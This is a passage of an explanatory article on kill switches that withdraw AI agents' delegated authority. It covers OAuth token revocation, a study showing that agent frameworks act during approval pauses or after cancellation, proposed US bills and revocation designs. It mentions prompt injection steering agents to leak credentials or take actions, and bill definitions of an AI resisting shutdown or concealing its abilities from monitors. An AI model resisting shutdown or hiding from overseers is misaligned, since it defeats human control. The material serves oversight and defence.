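# Global kill switches for AI agents: withdrawing all of a user's delegated authority at once

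## What AI agents are allowed to do for a user, and how permission is withdrawn

A global kill switch for AI agents is a proposed control that would let a person withdraw, in one step, all the authority they have delegated to AI agents, at every service and on every device. Delegated authority is the set of things an agent may do in a user's name because the user, or another agent acting for the user, allowed it. Examples are reading a mailbox and spending money from a card. The record of each permission is usually held by whoever controls the access, such as the mail provider, the bank or the phone, so without the switch a person who wants to withdraw every permission must deal with all of them.

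### How an agent comes to act in a user's name

*Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), by the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, describes AI agents as software that perceives its surroundings, reasons about goals and acts to reach them, sometimes on a user's behalf and sometimes with no user involved. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation (a standards body for online identity), South defines agents by whether they take action, which excludes chatbots that only produce text.

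*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as a loop. The user gives a program an instruction, and the program passes it to a large language model along with any context it has. The model picks a tool, such as a mail search or a payment form. The program calls the tool, returns the result to the model, and repeats the process until the model or the program's own logic ends the task. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has since adopted this draft of best practices. The draft also forbids giving the model any credentials, because hostile text could manipulate the model into disclosing them. In this design, the program holds the permissions and the model only chooses the next step.

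An agent can do something its user never asked for, even with valid permissions and no security breach, because it can misjudge what the user meant to allow. In ordinary software, clicking a button clearly records what the user wanted. South points out that an agent may have to infer how much the user meant to allow from a forwarded email thread or a scanned invoice with a voice command attached.

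### One OAuth grant, step by step

Before OAuth, the widely used standard for letting one program act for a user at another service, users often had to give the program their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems this caused. The program had to store the password, typically in readable form, and it gained far more access than the job needed. The user could cut off one program only by changing the password, which cut off all the others too.

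That last defect also served as a crude kill switch, at least within one service. OAuth gives each program its own permission, which the user can end without disturbing the rest, but a user who wants to withdraw them all now has many to end.

*The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the working draft of the standard's next version, defines four roles. Suppose a user, Ruth, wants an agent to handle her mail. Ruth is the resource owner. The agent is the client, the program that asks for access. The authorization server issues credentials after she gives permission, and the resource server holds her mail and decides whether to accept a request. One company may run both servers.

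1. The agent sends Ruth's browser to the authorization server with a request for certain scopes. A scope is a named limit on access, such as reading messages without sending any.
2. Ruth signs in at the authorization server, sees what the agent wants, and agrees. The agent never sees her password.
3. The authorization server sends her browser back to the agent with an authorization code, a temporary credential.
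4. The agent exchanges the code for an access token and, if the authorization server's policy allows it, a refresh token.
5. The agent attaches the access token to each request it makes to the resource server. That server checks the token and its scope, and if both are good it carries out the request.
6. When the access token expires, the resource server returns an error. The agent then sends the refresh token to the authorization server and receives a new access token.

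Ruth takes part once. Everything from step 4 onwards runs without her for as long as the refresh token lasts. The access token is usually short-lived. In a sample response in the bearer-token companion to *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), it expires after 3,600 seconds and comes with a refresh token. The refresh token can last much longer. Hardt and colleagues mention a server that extends the refresh token's life as long as the client uses it at least once every seven days. Under that rule, an agent that works every day would keep its access until somebody took it away.

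An access token is usually a bearer token, so anyone who holds it can use it exactly as the agent could. The resource server checks the token but doesn't check that the sender is the program it was issued to. A thief who copies the token from a log file, or a second program that receives it from the first, can get the same mail as the agent. Newer methods tie a token to one sender, who must prove knowledge of a secret key with each request. Hardt and colleagues recommend these methods but do not require them, so a design for withdrawing authority has to assume that copies may exist and make the token itself stop working, wherever it is.

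### The other forms authority takes

Permissions granted through OAuth are easier to track because the authorization server can record what Ruth allowed and to whom. Much of the access that agents hold has no such record.

An API key is a fixed string that a developer copies from a service and pastes into a program's settings. Kasselman and colleagues call static keys an antipattern for agents because a key works for anyone who holds it, doesn't identify the holder, usually stays valid for a long time and is awkward to replace. A saved password has the same problems and also gives access to the whole account.

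Agents that operate a web browser often need no credential of their own, because they work inside a session in which the user has already signed in. A service that wants to cut off an agent in Ruth's browser may therefore have to end Ruth's own session. Security Boulevard's *Beyond Chatbots* (2025), a trade-press summary of the OpenID Foundation whitepaper, says that current systems cannot tell a user's own action from her agent's. This describes browser sessions and shared passwords well, but it is too sweeping for OAuth, where the authorization server issues each token to a particular client. SecurityInformed, in another summary of the whitepaper, adds that browser agents bypass standard security checks.

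An agent may be able to pay with a card number saved in a browser, a card on file with a shop, or a digital wallet it has permission to use. It does not need to see the card number to spend. On phones and laptops, the operating system grants permission to read the screen, tap buttons, open files or see notifications. The device enforces these permissions locally, so a change on a server does not remove them unless an instruction also reaches the device.

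Agents can also use a user's authority indirectly. Many reach services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. The agent signs in to an MCP server, which makes its own authenticated request to the final service, such as the code host GitHub. South notes that this second connection often relies on custom arrangements. If Ruth ends the agent's access to the MCP server, the server's own credential for GitHub may well remain valid.

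A tool may also be another agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) counts agents created by other agents, including copies of themselves, as AI agents. Ruth may therefore have approved one agent but have four at work. Attribution is also a problem. A July 2026 draft submitted to the IETF (2026) describes agent sessions that all share a single identity, so they cannot be authorized or investigated individually.

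Agents can also hold authority of their own. OAuth lets a program obtain a token with its own credentials, without involving a user. Ruth did not delegate that authority, so a switch that withdraws her delegated authority would not affect it.

### Expiry, suspension and revocation

A permission can expire, be suspended or be revoked. Expiry is the end of a credential's set lifetime and needs no action from anyone. Kasselman and colleagues favour short lifetimes partly as an alternative to explicit revocation, since a credential that expires in minutes hardly needs to be revoked. Suspension blocks the use of a permission temporarily but keeps the record so that the user can restore it later, as when a bank freezes a card and unfreezes it the next day. Revocation makes a permission or credential invalid before it would have expired. Under OAuth, an agent whose refresh token is gone can regain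 access only by restarting the grant from the first step, with whatever sign-in and consent the authorization server requires.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), better known as RFC 7009, defines a standard way to cancel a single OAuth token. The client sends the token to a designated address at the authorization server. The server checks the client's credentials, confirms that the token belongs to that client, invalidates it and replies with a success code. It sends the same code if the token was already invalid, since the client's aim is already met. If the server replies that it is temporarily unavailable, the client must assume the token still works and may try again later.

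RFC 7009 requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends that they support revoking access tokens. When a client revokes a refresh token, a server that can revoke access tokens should also revoke those issued under the same grant. When a client revokes an access token, the server may also revoke the refresh token but doesn't have to. If it doesn't, the agent can use the refresh token to request a new access token.

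The duty for access tokens is weaker because of how resource servers check them. Some tokens are only references, which the resource server checks with the authorization server on each request, so a revoked token fails the next time it is used. Others carry their permissions inside them under a digital signature, and the resource server can accept them without contacting another server. A token of this kind can keep working after it is revoked, until it expires or the resource server is notified. With the one-hour lifetime in Jones and Hardt's sample, an agent that had just refreshed its token could keep reading mail for most of an hour after Ruth thought she had stopped it.

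A larger difficulty for Ruth is that RFC 7009 has the client send the revocation request, and in her case the client is the agent's own software. Lodderstedt and colleagues had in mind a user who logs out or uninstalls an app, which then revokes its own tokens. They state that the standard does not in general aim to counter token theft and abuse. It works when the agent's software cooperates, which Ruth cannot safely assume once the agent has begun to misbehave. They do note that users may revoke grants by other means, and that an authorization server might show a user the list of grants she has made. Parecki (2026), in *Global Token Revocation*, drafts a broader request that cancels all of a user's tokens at one authorization server. Both the list and the broader request cover only the server that offers them.

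### Ruth's evening

Suppose Ruth has several agents that between them read and send her mail, edit her calendar, send code changes to a shared software project, control her phone and pay by card. One evening she finds two sent messages she did not write, a meeting that has moved, and a charge on her card from a shop she has never used. She does not know whether an agent misread an instruction, a hostile email steered it, or somebody copied a token, and she may not know which agent is responsible.

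Her permissions might look like this, though the details vary from one provider to the next.

| What the agents can do | What they hold | Where Ruth ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Read and send mail | An OAuth grant | The mail account's page of connected apps |
| Edit the calendar | An OAuth grant from a different provider | That provider's own page of connected apps |
| Push code | An API key in a settings file | The key page at the code host |
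| Control the phone | Operating-system permissions | The phone's settings |
| Pay by card | A card saved with a payment service | The payment service or the card's issuer |

Ruth has to remember that each of these exists, sign in to each place, find the right page and work out which entry belongs to an agent. If each one takes her four minutes, the last permission stays live for twenty minutes after she starts, which is long enough for an agent to send a great many messages. She also has to choose the order under stress, and if she begins with the mail, the card stays open while she works on it. She may be doing this on the phone that one of the agents controls.

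Cutting off only the agent at fault would spare the ones doing useful work, but a user may not yet know which agent that is. The argument for a global switch is that, in this situation, stopping every agent for a while does less harm than leaving them all running while she finds out which one to stop.

Replacing Ruth's five controls with one switch raises three questions. The first is what the switch covers, including whether it disables the API key she pasted into a settings file two years ago or the sub-agent she never knew about. The second is how fast it works, since some services may go on accepting a token after it has been revoked. The third is who may use it. Requiring too little proof would let a stranger shut down Ruth's agents at any time, while requiring too much could leave her hunting for a recovery code as the charges keep arriving.

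## Withdrawing permission, stopping a program and shutting down a model

"Kill switch" can mean withdrawing an agent's authority, stopping the program that runs the agent, or shutting down the model that the program calls. Different people can do each of these, and each leaves something running.

| Act | Who can do it | What can carry on afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing authority | The user, or the service that accepts the permission | The agent's program, and anything it can do without asking a service |
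| Stopping the running agent | Whoever controls the computer it runs on: Ruth for her laptop, a company for an agent it hosts | Every token, key and saved card, and any other program that holds a copy |
| Shutting down the model | The company that hosts the model, or a government that can give that company orders | The same credentials, commands already under way, and programs that can switch to another model |

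Suppose somebody has copied Ruth's mail token from a log file. Even if she closes the agent on her laptop, the thief's copy still opens her mailbox. Shutting down the model doesn't help either, because the thief can read her mail with an ordinary script. The token has to be revoked, and only the mail provider can do that.

Suppose an agent on Ruth's laptop has misread an instruction to clear out old drafts and has started a script that deletes her documents one by one. The script runs under her own login, so it can delete anything she can, and no online service checks the deletions. Revoking all her tokens would not stop it. Shutting down the model wouldn't either, because the script is already written and runs without the model. Ruth has to stop the script itself, and closing the agent's window may not stop it. On her own devices, a global kill switch therefore has to revoke tokens and also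 either stop the agents' programs or take away their access to her files.

A model shutdown is useful when Ruth has no control over the agent. If a swindler runs an agent on his own computer, using accounts he opened himself, she has given it no permissions that she could withdraw, and she cannot stop the program. The company that hosts the model can cut off his access, at least until he finds another model.

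The US Department of Commerce has already used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). A shutdown like that leaves all of a user's tokens valid, because they are not stored in the model. It may also be hard to carry out. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that a company can turn off individual servers, but no single button shuts down a strong AI system, because it runs across many computers.

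### Does an agent stop when someone tells it to?

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether stopping the program works in six agent frameworks, the software libraries that developers use to build agents. A framework runs the loop of consulting the model and calling tools, and it usually gives the developer a way to interrupt that loop. The agent can pause until a person approves an action, a person can cancel the whole run, or a time limit can end it.

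Khan first spelled out what somebody who uses these controls would expect of them:

- **Approval.** While the agent waits for a person's decision, no action that needs approval takes place.
- **Rejection.** An action that the person rejects never takes place.
- **Resumption.** When the agent carries on after a pause, no action takes place twice.
- **Cancellation and timeout.** Once the agent has reported that it has stopped, nothing more from that run takes effect.

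In this definition, an action "takes place" when the tool can no longer undo it by itself, such as when it hands an email over for delivery. Preparatory work doesn't count, so an agent may keep computing after a cancellation without breaking the contract, as long as this has no effect on the outside world.

No framework promises all this in a formal specification. Khan infers it from the names of the controls and from documentation, such as a passage in one framework's manual about pausing the whole workflow. A framework's maintainers could reply that they never offered such a guarantee. Khan leaves open whether any given failure is a bug or a design choice, but the result is the same either way for the person who clicked "reject".

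The tests used no AI model, so any failure had to come from the framework. Each test was a small program in which ordinary functions stood in for the agent's steps and log entries for actions such as sending an email. Khan decided beforehand what would count as a failure, then checked when each entry appeared and how often.

| Framework | Acts during an approval pause | Repeats an action on resuming | Acts after cancellation | Acts after a timeout |
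|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | Has no such pause | Not tested | Yes | Yes, and reports the timeout late |
| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of the six frameworks satisfied the whole contract. Some entries depend on how a developer writes a tool. In LangGraph's Python version, for example, cancellation worked for one common kind of tool and failed for another. CrewAI collects human feedback only after a tool has run, so it had no approval pause to test, and its only failures were on cancellation and timeouts. The "No" entries show that a framework can avoid some of these failures. The OpenAI software, for instance, does not allow a time limit on a kind of tool that it could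 not interrupt.

The failure during an approval pause is the most serious, because the pause exists to prevent an action until somebody has agreed to it. It happens because frameworks run several branches of an agent's work at once. For example, an agent that handles a shop's customer accounts might ask a manager in one branch whether to close an account, while another branch in the same step emails the customer that the account is closed. The framework pauses the first branch but lets the second run, so the customer already has the email when the manager clicks "reject".

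Managers could not prevent the leak by responding faster, because the action is over before the framework returns control to anyone who could object. Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph and recorded what happened to every action in them. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request took place during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did, and neither did any of the 363 that depended on the approval, so the leak is confined to one step. In a separate demonstration, a real web request reached its destination about half a second before the scripted rejection.

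### How often this would happen

The tests without a model show what the frameworks allow. To see whether real models would trigger the failure, Khan ran four of them through LangGraph on three tasks, with 300 runs per model. An action took place during the approval pause in 133 of the runs with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's chat model. The total was 215 of 1,200 runs, or about 18%.

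Khan chose the three tasks behind this figure because they were prone to the problem. The test program also put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on another, so a leak was practically certain whenever a model proposed to do several things at once. A leak did follow every time, and Khan acknowledges that the mechanism predicts this. The live runs therefore measure how often a model proposes such a plan. Over a wider set of ten tasks, also written for the study, the rate was 14% for GPT-4o and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

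In more ordinary work, the models mostly took one consequential action at a time. Khan examined 431 turns of tool use on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for shops and airlines written by other researchers. In 71 of those turns, a model proposed an action that would need approval. The models never paired such an action with a harmless lookup, the combination used in the ten written tasks. GPT-4o put two or more consequential actions into one turn in 9 of its 52 cases, and Claude never did.

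Whether a model issues several actions at once seems to depend more on the kind of task than on how cautious the model is. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent parts, such as releasing a piece of software and telling colleagues about it, the model issued both actions together in all 500 runs. Many real errands are like this. Of the 115 shop tasks in τ-bench, 45 need at least two consequential actions, as do 15 of the 50 airline tasks. A user whose agent usually takes one action at a time is relying on the current model's behavior, which may change in the next version.

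Khan also searched the public pages where users report faults in the six frameworks and found 13 reports of the same kinds of failure. Five concern parallel approval requests, six concern repeated actions and two concern cancellation, including a LlamaIndex program that ran to the end after its user had cancelled it. Nobody reported that an action had gone ahead while they were deciding whether to approve it. Khan suggests that users might not notice this failure, but for now the evidence for it comes from the laboratory. The 13 reports also don't give a failure rate, since nobody knows how many runs went well.

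### A gate outside the agent

Khan's repair leaves the frameworks as they are and adds a separate program, called SoundGate, between the agent's tools and the outside world. Before a tool sends an email or takes a payment, it submits the action to the gate under two labels, one for the run and one for the particular action. The gate then applies four rules that match the four parts of the contract:

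1. It holds an action that needs approval until a decision arrives.
2. It refuses an action that a person has rejected, even if the agent submits it again.
3. It refuses an action that it has already released once.
4. It refuses everything from a run that somebody has cancelled, however late the request arrives.

Routing every action through the gate cut the number of leaks in the 1,200 live runs from 215 to zero. The gate also blocked the failures that Khan had found in each framework. A gate that refused everything would pass those tests too, so Khan ran 20 customer-service episodes in which the gate approved each action automatically. All 20 actions the agent submitted went through, with a typical delay of about a thousandth of a second. Khan also planted hostile instructions in the material an agent was reading, and the gate held the resulting actions too.

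The gate does not stop the agent. The agent's program keeps running and reading while an action waits, and it may keep working for some time after a cancellation, but its actions don't get through. In effect, Khan fixed the stop button by using the method of revocation, which refuses an action at the place where it would happen and so doesn't depend on the program's cooperation.

That method works only if every action passes through the gate. A developer who forgets to connect one tool leaves a way around it. On Linux, Khan closed most of that gap by having the operating system block any network connection that did not lead to the gate, so a forgotten tool failed visibly. The gate must also be running. A tool that can't reach it has to refuse the action (known as "failing closed"), so a broken gate halts legitimate work too. The gate also cannot recall an email it has already released.

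The study is a preprint by a single independent researcher, who also built the remedy it recommends. It covers particular versions of open-source frameworks, and their maintainers may since have fixed some of the faults. Khan could not test closed agents that companies host on their own servers, because the tests require running the software locally. If Ruth rents her agent from a large company, she can't tell from these results whether the agent's stop button works.

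Ruth has reason not to depend on a global kill switch that only sends each agent an instruction to stop, because it would rely on controls that failed in some way in every framework tested. She also cannot install a gate inside somebody else's agent. But her mail provider's servers are already where Khan put the gate, because every request to read or send her mail passes through them. If the provider refuses the agent's token, the agent loses access to her mail even if it hasn't noticed the instruction to stop.

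### Stop buttons for administrators

On computers that a company manages, an administrator can use security software from vendors such as CrowdStrike to end a program or disconnect the machine from the network. Both controls work on an agent much as they do on a virus. The administrator may also be able to withdraw the agent's sign-ins through the company's identity provider, the system staff use to sign in to other services.

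These tools suit an organization with a security team and an inventory of its machines. They do little for Ruth, whose agents run partly on her own phone and partly on the servers of companies she has never dealt with directly. They also require somebody to know which agent to stop. Ruth did not know on the evening things went wrong, and a company whose agents share one identity may not know either. Disconnecting a whole machine removes the need to identify the program at fault, but hosted agents keep running and any token that has left the machine remains usable.

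### Two bills in Congress

The kill switches that lawmakers have proposed act on the model. The more detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill will have no legal force unless both chambers pass it and the president signs it.

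A U.S. House of Representatives draft dated 13 July, which Lieu published on his website, shows how the law would work. It would apply to a company that met three tests:

- It operates an AI system whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power, or a product that contains such a system.
- It offers that system to others, for instance as an online service.
- It earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

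The Secretary of Homeland Security would review these definitions every year. Systems that a company offers only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

Each company would have to be able to stop its model from producing output, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down entirely. The secretary would also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving the operations that depend on it to a backup.

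The secretary could order a company to use these powers after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The U.S. House of Representatives draft counts four things as incidents, provided that they happen outside structured testing:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
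- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from those monitoring it;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

A company that received an order would have to carry it out, preserve the model and its records, and notify users as far as practicable. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force during that time and while the request was pending. If the secretary had not answered after five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Breaking the emergency rules could cost it up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

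Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed an AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States. On 16 September 2026 he asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected because such an open-ended rule might cover search engines and medical software. Paul suggested a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay. The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* describes the proposal as officially dead. That is an overstatement, because the objection blocks only the shortcut and the bill can still advance by the ordinary route.

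H.R. 9917 would let the government order a shutdown, whereas Kennedy's bill would leave that decision to the companies that make the models. Neither bill would give it to the user. In the House draft, users are people whom a company must notify or whose accounts it may have to suspend.

The House bill is also aimed at larger harms than Ruth's. Two strange emails and an unexplained charge fall far short of ten deaths or $100 million. The loss-of-control category has no minimum harm, so on a literal reading it might cover an agent that pursued a goal nobody intended, but the secretary would still have to determine that it did and choose to act. Even then, the order would go to the company that runs the model. Ruth's mail provider, her bank and the site that hosts her code would receive no instruction and would keep accepting her agents' credentials from any program that presented them.

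The bill might still help her indirectly. A company that had built a way to cut off a single account on the government's order could offer the same control to the account holder, although the bill would not require it to.

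## Reaching every permission an agent holds

Ruth's mail provider can block her agents at its own servers, but it has no control over her calendar, her code or her card. To cover them all, a global kill switch needs a list of the permissions her agents hold, a way to tell those permissions from her own, and a way to send an instruction to every service that accepts them. Companies that manage their staff's accounts already have some of this, but private users have very little.

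### Making the list

Each service keeps its own record of what Ruth has allowed, and even one service can be hard to search. GitHub's *Revoke authorizations or tokens*, a guide for administrators of company accounts, covers five kinds of credential that people and programs use on the site and points to several settings pages for managing them. If an agent reaches GitHub through an MCP server, GitHub may list the access under the name of the server's maker, which Ruth might not connect with her agent. A key she created two years ago has only the label she gave it then, which may well be something uninformative like "test".

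Companies can buy tools for this. Okta, which sells sign-in systems to businesses, offers a register of a company's AI agents. To find unregistered agents, Okta monitors company-managed browsers and detects when an employee grants a program access through OAuth. That method misses a key pasted into a settings file, although Okta says it also looks for agents on devices and on the network. Nobody monitors Ruth's laptop this way, and she might not want that.

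A switch doesn't need a complete list of permissions if each service looks up Ruth's account and revokes everything it has issued in her name. The switch then needs only a list of services, which is shorter and changes less often. However, this also revokes the credentials on Ruth's own phone and laptop.

### Telling the agent from its user

With OAuth, a service can identify which program holds each token. But nothing in the basic exchange marks a program as an AI agent, so the mail app on Ruth's phone and the agent that answers her mail look like the same kind of client. Some programs are both, such as a mail app with a built-in agent. Personal keys are worse, because a service can't tell whether Ruth, a script she wrote or an agent is using one.

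An agent in Ruth's own browser is the hardest case. When she signs in to a site, the site stores a cookie in her browser, which the browser sends back with every later request. If an agent then clicks a button in the same browser, the request carries the same cookie and comes from the same machine. Because Ruth and the agent share one credential, the site can't revoke the agent's access alone.

Ending the session stops both of them, but an agent that still controls Ruth's browser regains access as soon as she signs in again. The browser or the operating system can instead take away the agent's permission to click and type, which leaves Ruth signed in. That doesn't stop somebody who has copied the cookie, or an agent that works in a browser on its maker's servers, where Ruth signed in on its behalf. The safest order is therefore to remove the agent's control of the browser first and then end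 the session.

A site could avoid the problem by giving each agent its own labelled session, so that it could refuse the agent and keep serving Ruth. Each site would have to build this feature, and the agent would have to use the labelled session instead of Ruth's.

### A hub at the identity provider

One design puts the switch at the user's identity provider. For example, Ruth might sign in to her calendar and the code host with her mail account, which would then serve as her identity provider.

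1. Ruth activates the switch in her mail account.
2. The provider revokes the mail tokens that it issued to her agents.
3. It looks up the other services where she signs in with this account, and finds the calendar and the code host.
4. It sends each of them a command to revoke the tokens issued in her name.
5. The calendar's authorization server finds the agent's refresh token among them and revokes it.

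The identity provider has no record of the calendar agent's permission, because Ruth granted it at the calendar. The provider doesn't need one, since the command identifies Ruth and the calendar's server searches for the permission.

Businesses already use hubs like this. Okta's *Introducing Universal Logout for all Adaptive MFA customers* (2025) describes a control that lets an administrator end sessions and revoke tokens across the applications that a company's staff sign in to through Okta.

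The hub would miss Ruth's payment service if she opened that account with a separate password. It would also miss her phone's permissions, which aren't on any server, and probably the API key in her settings file, unless the code host treats keys as tokens. Many people sign in to some services with one identity provider, to others with a second, and to the rest with passwords, so a single hub would cover only some of their services.

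Ruth must trust the identity provider with the power to sign her out of every connected service. The provider also learns which services she uses, though it mostly knows that already. If the provider has an outage, the switch doesn't work and her agents keep running, because the calendar can accept a token it has already issued without contacting the provider. The same would happen if she lost her password for the provider.

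### A gateway that every action passes through

Khan's SoundGate sat between one agent and the outside world. A gateway for Ruth would do the same for all her agents and also hold their credentials.

1. When Ruth sets up the gateway, she connects her mail, calendar, code host and payment service to it. The gateway stores the tokens and keys, and each agent receives only a credential for the gateway.
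2. An agent that wants to move a meeting sends the request to the gateway.
3. The gateway checks that Ruth has allowed this agent to change her calendar, attaches the real token and forwards the request.
4. When Ruth activates the switch, the gateway refuses every further request from every agent.
5. It can then revoke the stored tokens at each service, in case a copy exists elsewhere.

This design deals with two of the three difficulties. The gateway holds the permissions, so it has a list of them. Only agents use it, so it can distinguish them from Ruth, whose own phone and laptop connect directly to the services and keep working. The switch also works on API keys, which no OAuth command can revoke. Okta's *Give every AI agent an identity* describes a similar commercial product, which routes agents' tool calls through a gateway, checks there that a user delegated the authority, and keeps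 credentials in a vault. This is the vendor's own description, and it is aimed at companies.

The gateway has no effect on requests that bypass it. An agent in Ruth's browser uses her cookie and doesn't need the stored tokens, and an agent that taps buttons on her phone acts through the phone's apps. The old key in the settings file also keeps working until she deletes it at the code host and gives the gateway a new one. A company can block other routes on its own network, as Khan did on a single computer, but few private users could do that across all their devices.

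Ruth has to trust the gateway's operator far more than a hub's, because the operator holds working credentials for everything and can read whatever passes through. An outage is less dangerous than with the hub, since if the gateway fails closed, her agents stop and she can carry on by hand. A break-in is much worse. The thief can copy all the credentials at once and use them without going through the gateway, so its switch will stop her agents but not the thief. Only the fifth step would stop him, and only at services that offer a way to revoke the stolen credentials.

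### A broadcast to each service

With a broadcast, each service subscribes in advance to notices from a sender it trusts, so no company in the middle has to hold Ruth's credentials or issue commands.

1. Ruth activates the switch, and the sender issues a notice that she has withdrawn her agents' authority.
2. Every subscribed service receives the notice and matches it to one of its own accounts.
3. Each service decides what to do, and ideally refuses her agents from then on.

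The OpenID Foundation publishes a standard for such notices, the Shared Signals Framework. Parecki compares two of its event types. "Session Revoked" means that a user's session at the identity provider has ended, and the service receiving it may act on it or ignore it. "Account Disabled" has a clearer meaning and strongly implies that the service should disable the account too, but users can opt out of having these events sent. Neither event distinguishes Ruth from her agents, so a service that received one would still have to guess which tokens she wanted to revoke. The foundation could define a new event that makes this distinction.

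A broadcast has no effect on services that haven't subscribed, or on those that subscribe but don't act on it. Parecki adds that receiving these events takes a service more work than accepting a direct command, which may deter smaller services. Ruth has to trust each service to act on the notice, and she can't tell just from sending it whether any of them did. If the sender fails, no notice goes out and all the tokens stay valid. Services could guard against that by accepting notices from several senders, but each additional sender could also cut her off. Delivery also takes time, and a service that is offline may not receive the notice until later.

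None of the three designs covers all of Ruth's permissions. She would come closest by combining a gateway for the agents she sets up deliberately, a command to each service for tokens outside the gateway, and a local control on each device. That combination would still need a command that services understand.

### The Global Token Revocation draft

Parecki, who works at Okta, drafted *Global Token Revocation* as a standard form for the command that a hub or a company's security software would send to an authorization server. The command is a single web request to a fixed address at that server. Its body has one field, called `sub_id`, which identifies the person whose tokens the server should revoke. The draft gives examples of three forms it could take:

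- an email address;
- an identifier that the authorization server itself uses for the account;
- the name of an identity provider together with the identifier that this provider uses for the person.

If Ruth opened her calendar account with an old email address and the hub sends her current one, the server reports that it found no such user, and the agent keeps its tokens. The third form avoids this mismatch for any service she signs in to through the identity provider, because the service received the same identifier when she signed in.

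The server must also check who sent the request. Parecki recommends that the caller attach a JSON Web Token, a short digitally signed statement containing the caller's identity, the exact address of the revocation endpoint, a unique number, the time of creation and an expiry time, preferably five minutes later. An identity provider should sign it with the private key it already uses to confirm sign-ins, so that the server can check the signature with a public key it already has. The address prevents a dishonest service from forwarding the request to another service, and the unique number prevents anyone from using the statement twice. The server should also accept requests only for users who belong to that caller, since a forged request could log people out of everything they use.

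Ruth takes no part in this exchange. The draft covers the step from the hub to the service but doesn't specify how the hub would confirm that she wants the command sent.

Once the server has accepted the caller and found the user, it has three duties:

- It **must** revoke all of the user's active refresh tokens.
- It **should** invalidate all of the user's access tokens.
- It **must** make the user sign in again before it issues any new token.

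As in RFC 7009, the "should" is weaker because a service can accept some access tokens without contacting the server that issued them. Cancelling those tokens takes an extra measure, such as a compact status list that services can check, and Parecki decided that requiring this might burden implementers too much. A server can therefore skip access tokens and still report success.

If the request succeeds, the server returns the response code 204, which means only that it has accepted the request and begun the revocation. A large service may keep token records in many places and finish revoking them after it has replied. If the caller needs to know when the revocation is complete, the server may send it a "Session Revoked" event through Shared Signals, but this is optional, and the two sides have to arrange it in advance. If a kill switch showed Ruth a green tick for every 204, she might think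 a revocation was complete when it had only begun.

The command also revokes Ruth's own access, because it has no field for limiting it to agents. The mail app on her phone loses its refresh token along with the agent, and Parecki expects the user to be logged out on all devices. That suits the cases he had in mind, such as an employee who has just lost her job or an account that a stranger has taken over, but Ruth needs her mailbox at that moment to find out what the agent sent. The draft also doesn't instruct the server to delete its record of her consent to the agent. If the server keeps that record, an agent that still controls her browser might get new tokens after her next sign-in without her seeing another approval request.

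Older logout standards from the OpenID Foundation would do less. Parecki notes that one redirects the user's browser, so it works only if the user is active on the site at the time. Another, Back-Channel Logout, sends a message directly between servers and ends the user's sessions, but it doesn't mention access tokens. It also advises against revoking refresh tokens issued for offline access, which let a program work while its user is away. An agent that answers mail overnight would normally hold one of these tokens.

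Parecki's draft expired at the end of August 2026, six months after its last revision. It was still an individual submission without the IETF's endorsement, and its IETF record lists no replacement. Services can still implement the expired draft, and Parecki can revive it by posting a new version. For now, a company that wants to build Ruth's switch has no agreed command for it to send.

### What Okta's and GitHub's controls cover

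Okta sells a manual kill switch for AI agents. According to an Okta support article, an administrator has to disable the agent's record, the application linked to it, and the authorization server that issues its tokens. The agent then can't obtain new tokens, but those it already has remain valid until they expire or the administrator revokes them. Any other program that relies on the same authorization server would presumably also be unable to obtain new tokens.

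Suspicious behaviour by an agent does not activate the switch. Okta advises customers who want a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for staff. It plans automatic triggers but hasn't released them.

An Okta product announcement, by contrast, describes a "kill switch" that can instantly revoke all of an agent's access tokens across a whole company. It calls this Universal Logout for AI Agents, so it may be a different feature from the one in the support article. A customer who read only the announcement might well disable the three components and assume the agent had stopped.

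Okta's procedure also works on one agent at a time, so the administrator has to know which agent to disable. GitHub's controls start from the person instead, which brings them closer to what Ruth needs, though only at one service. GitHub built them up over about six months in 2026:

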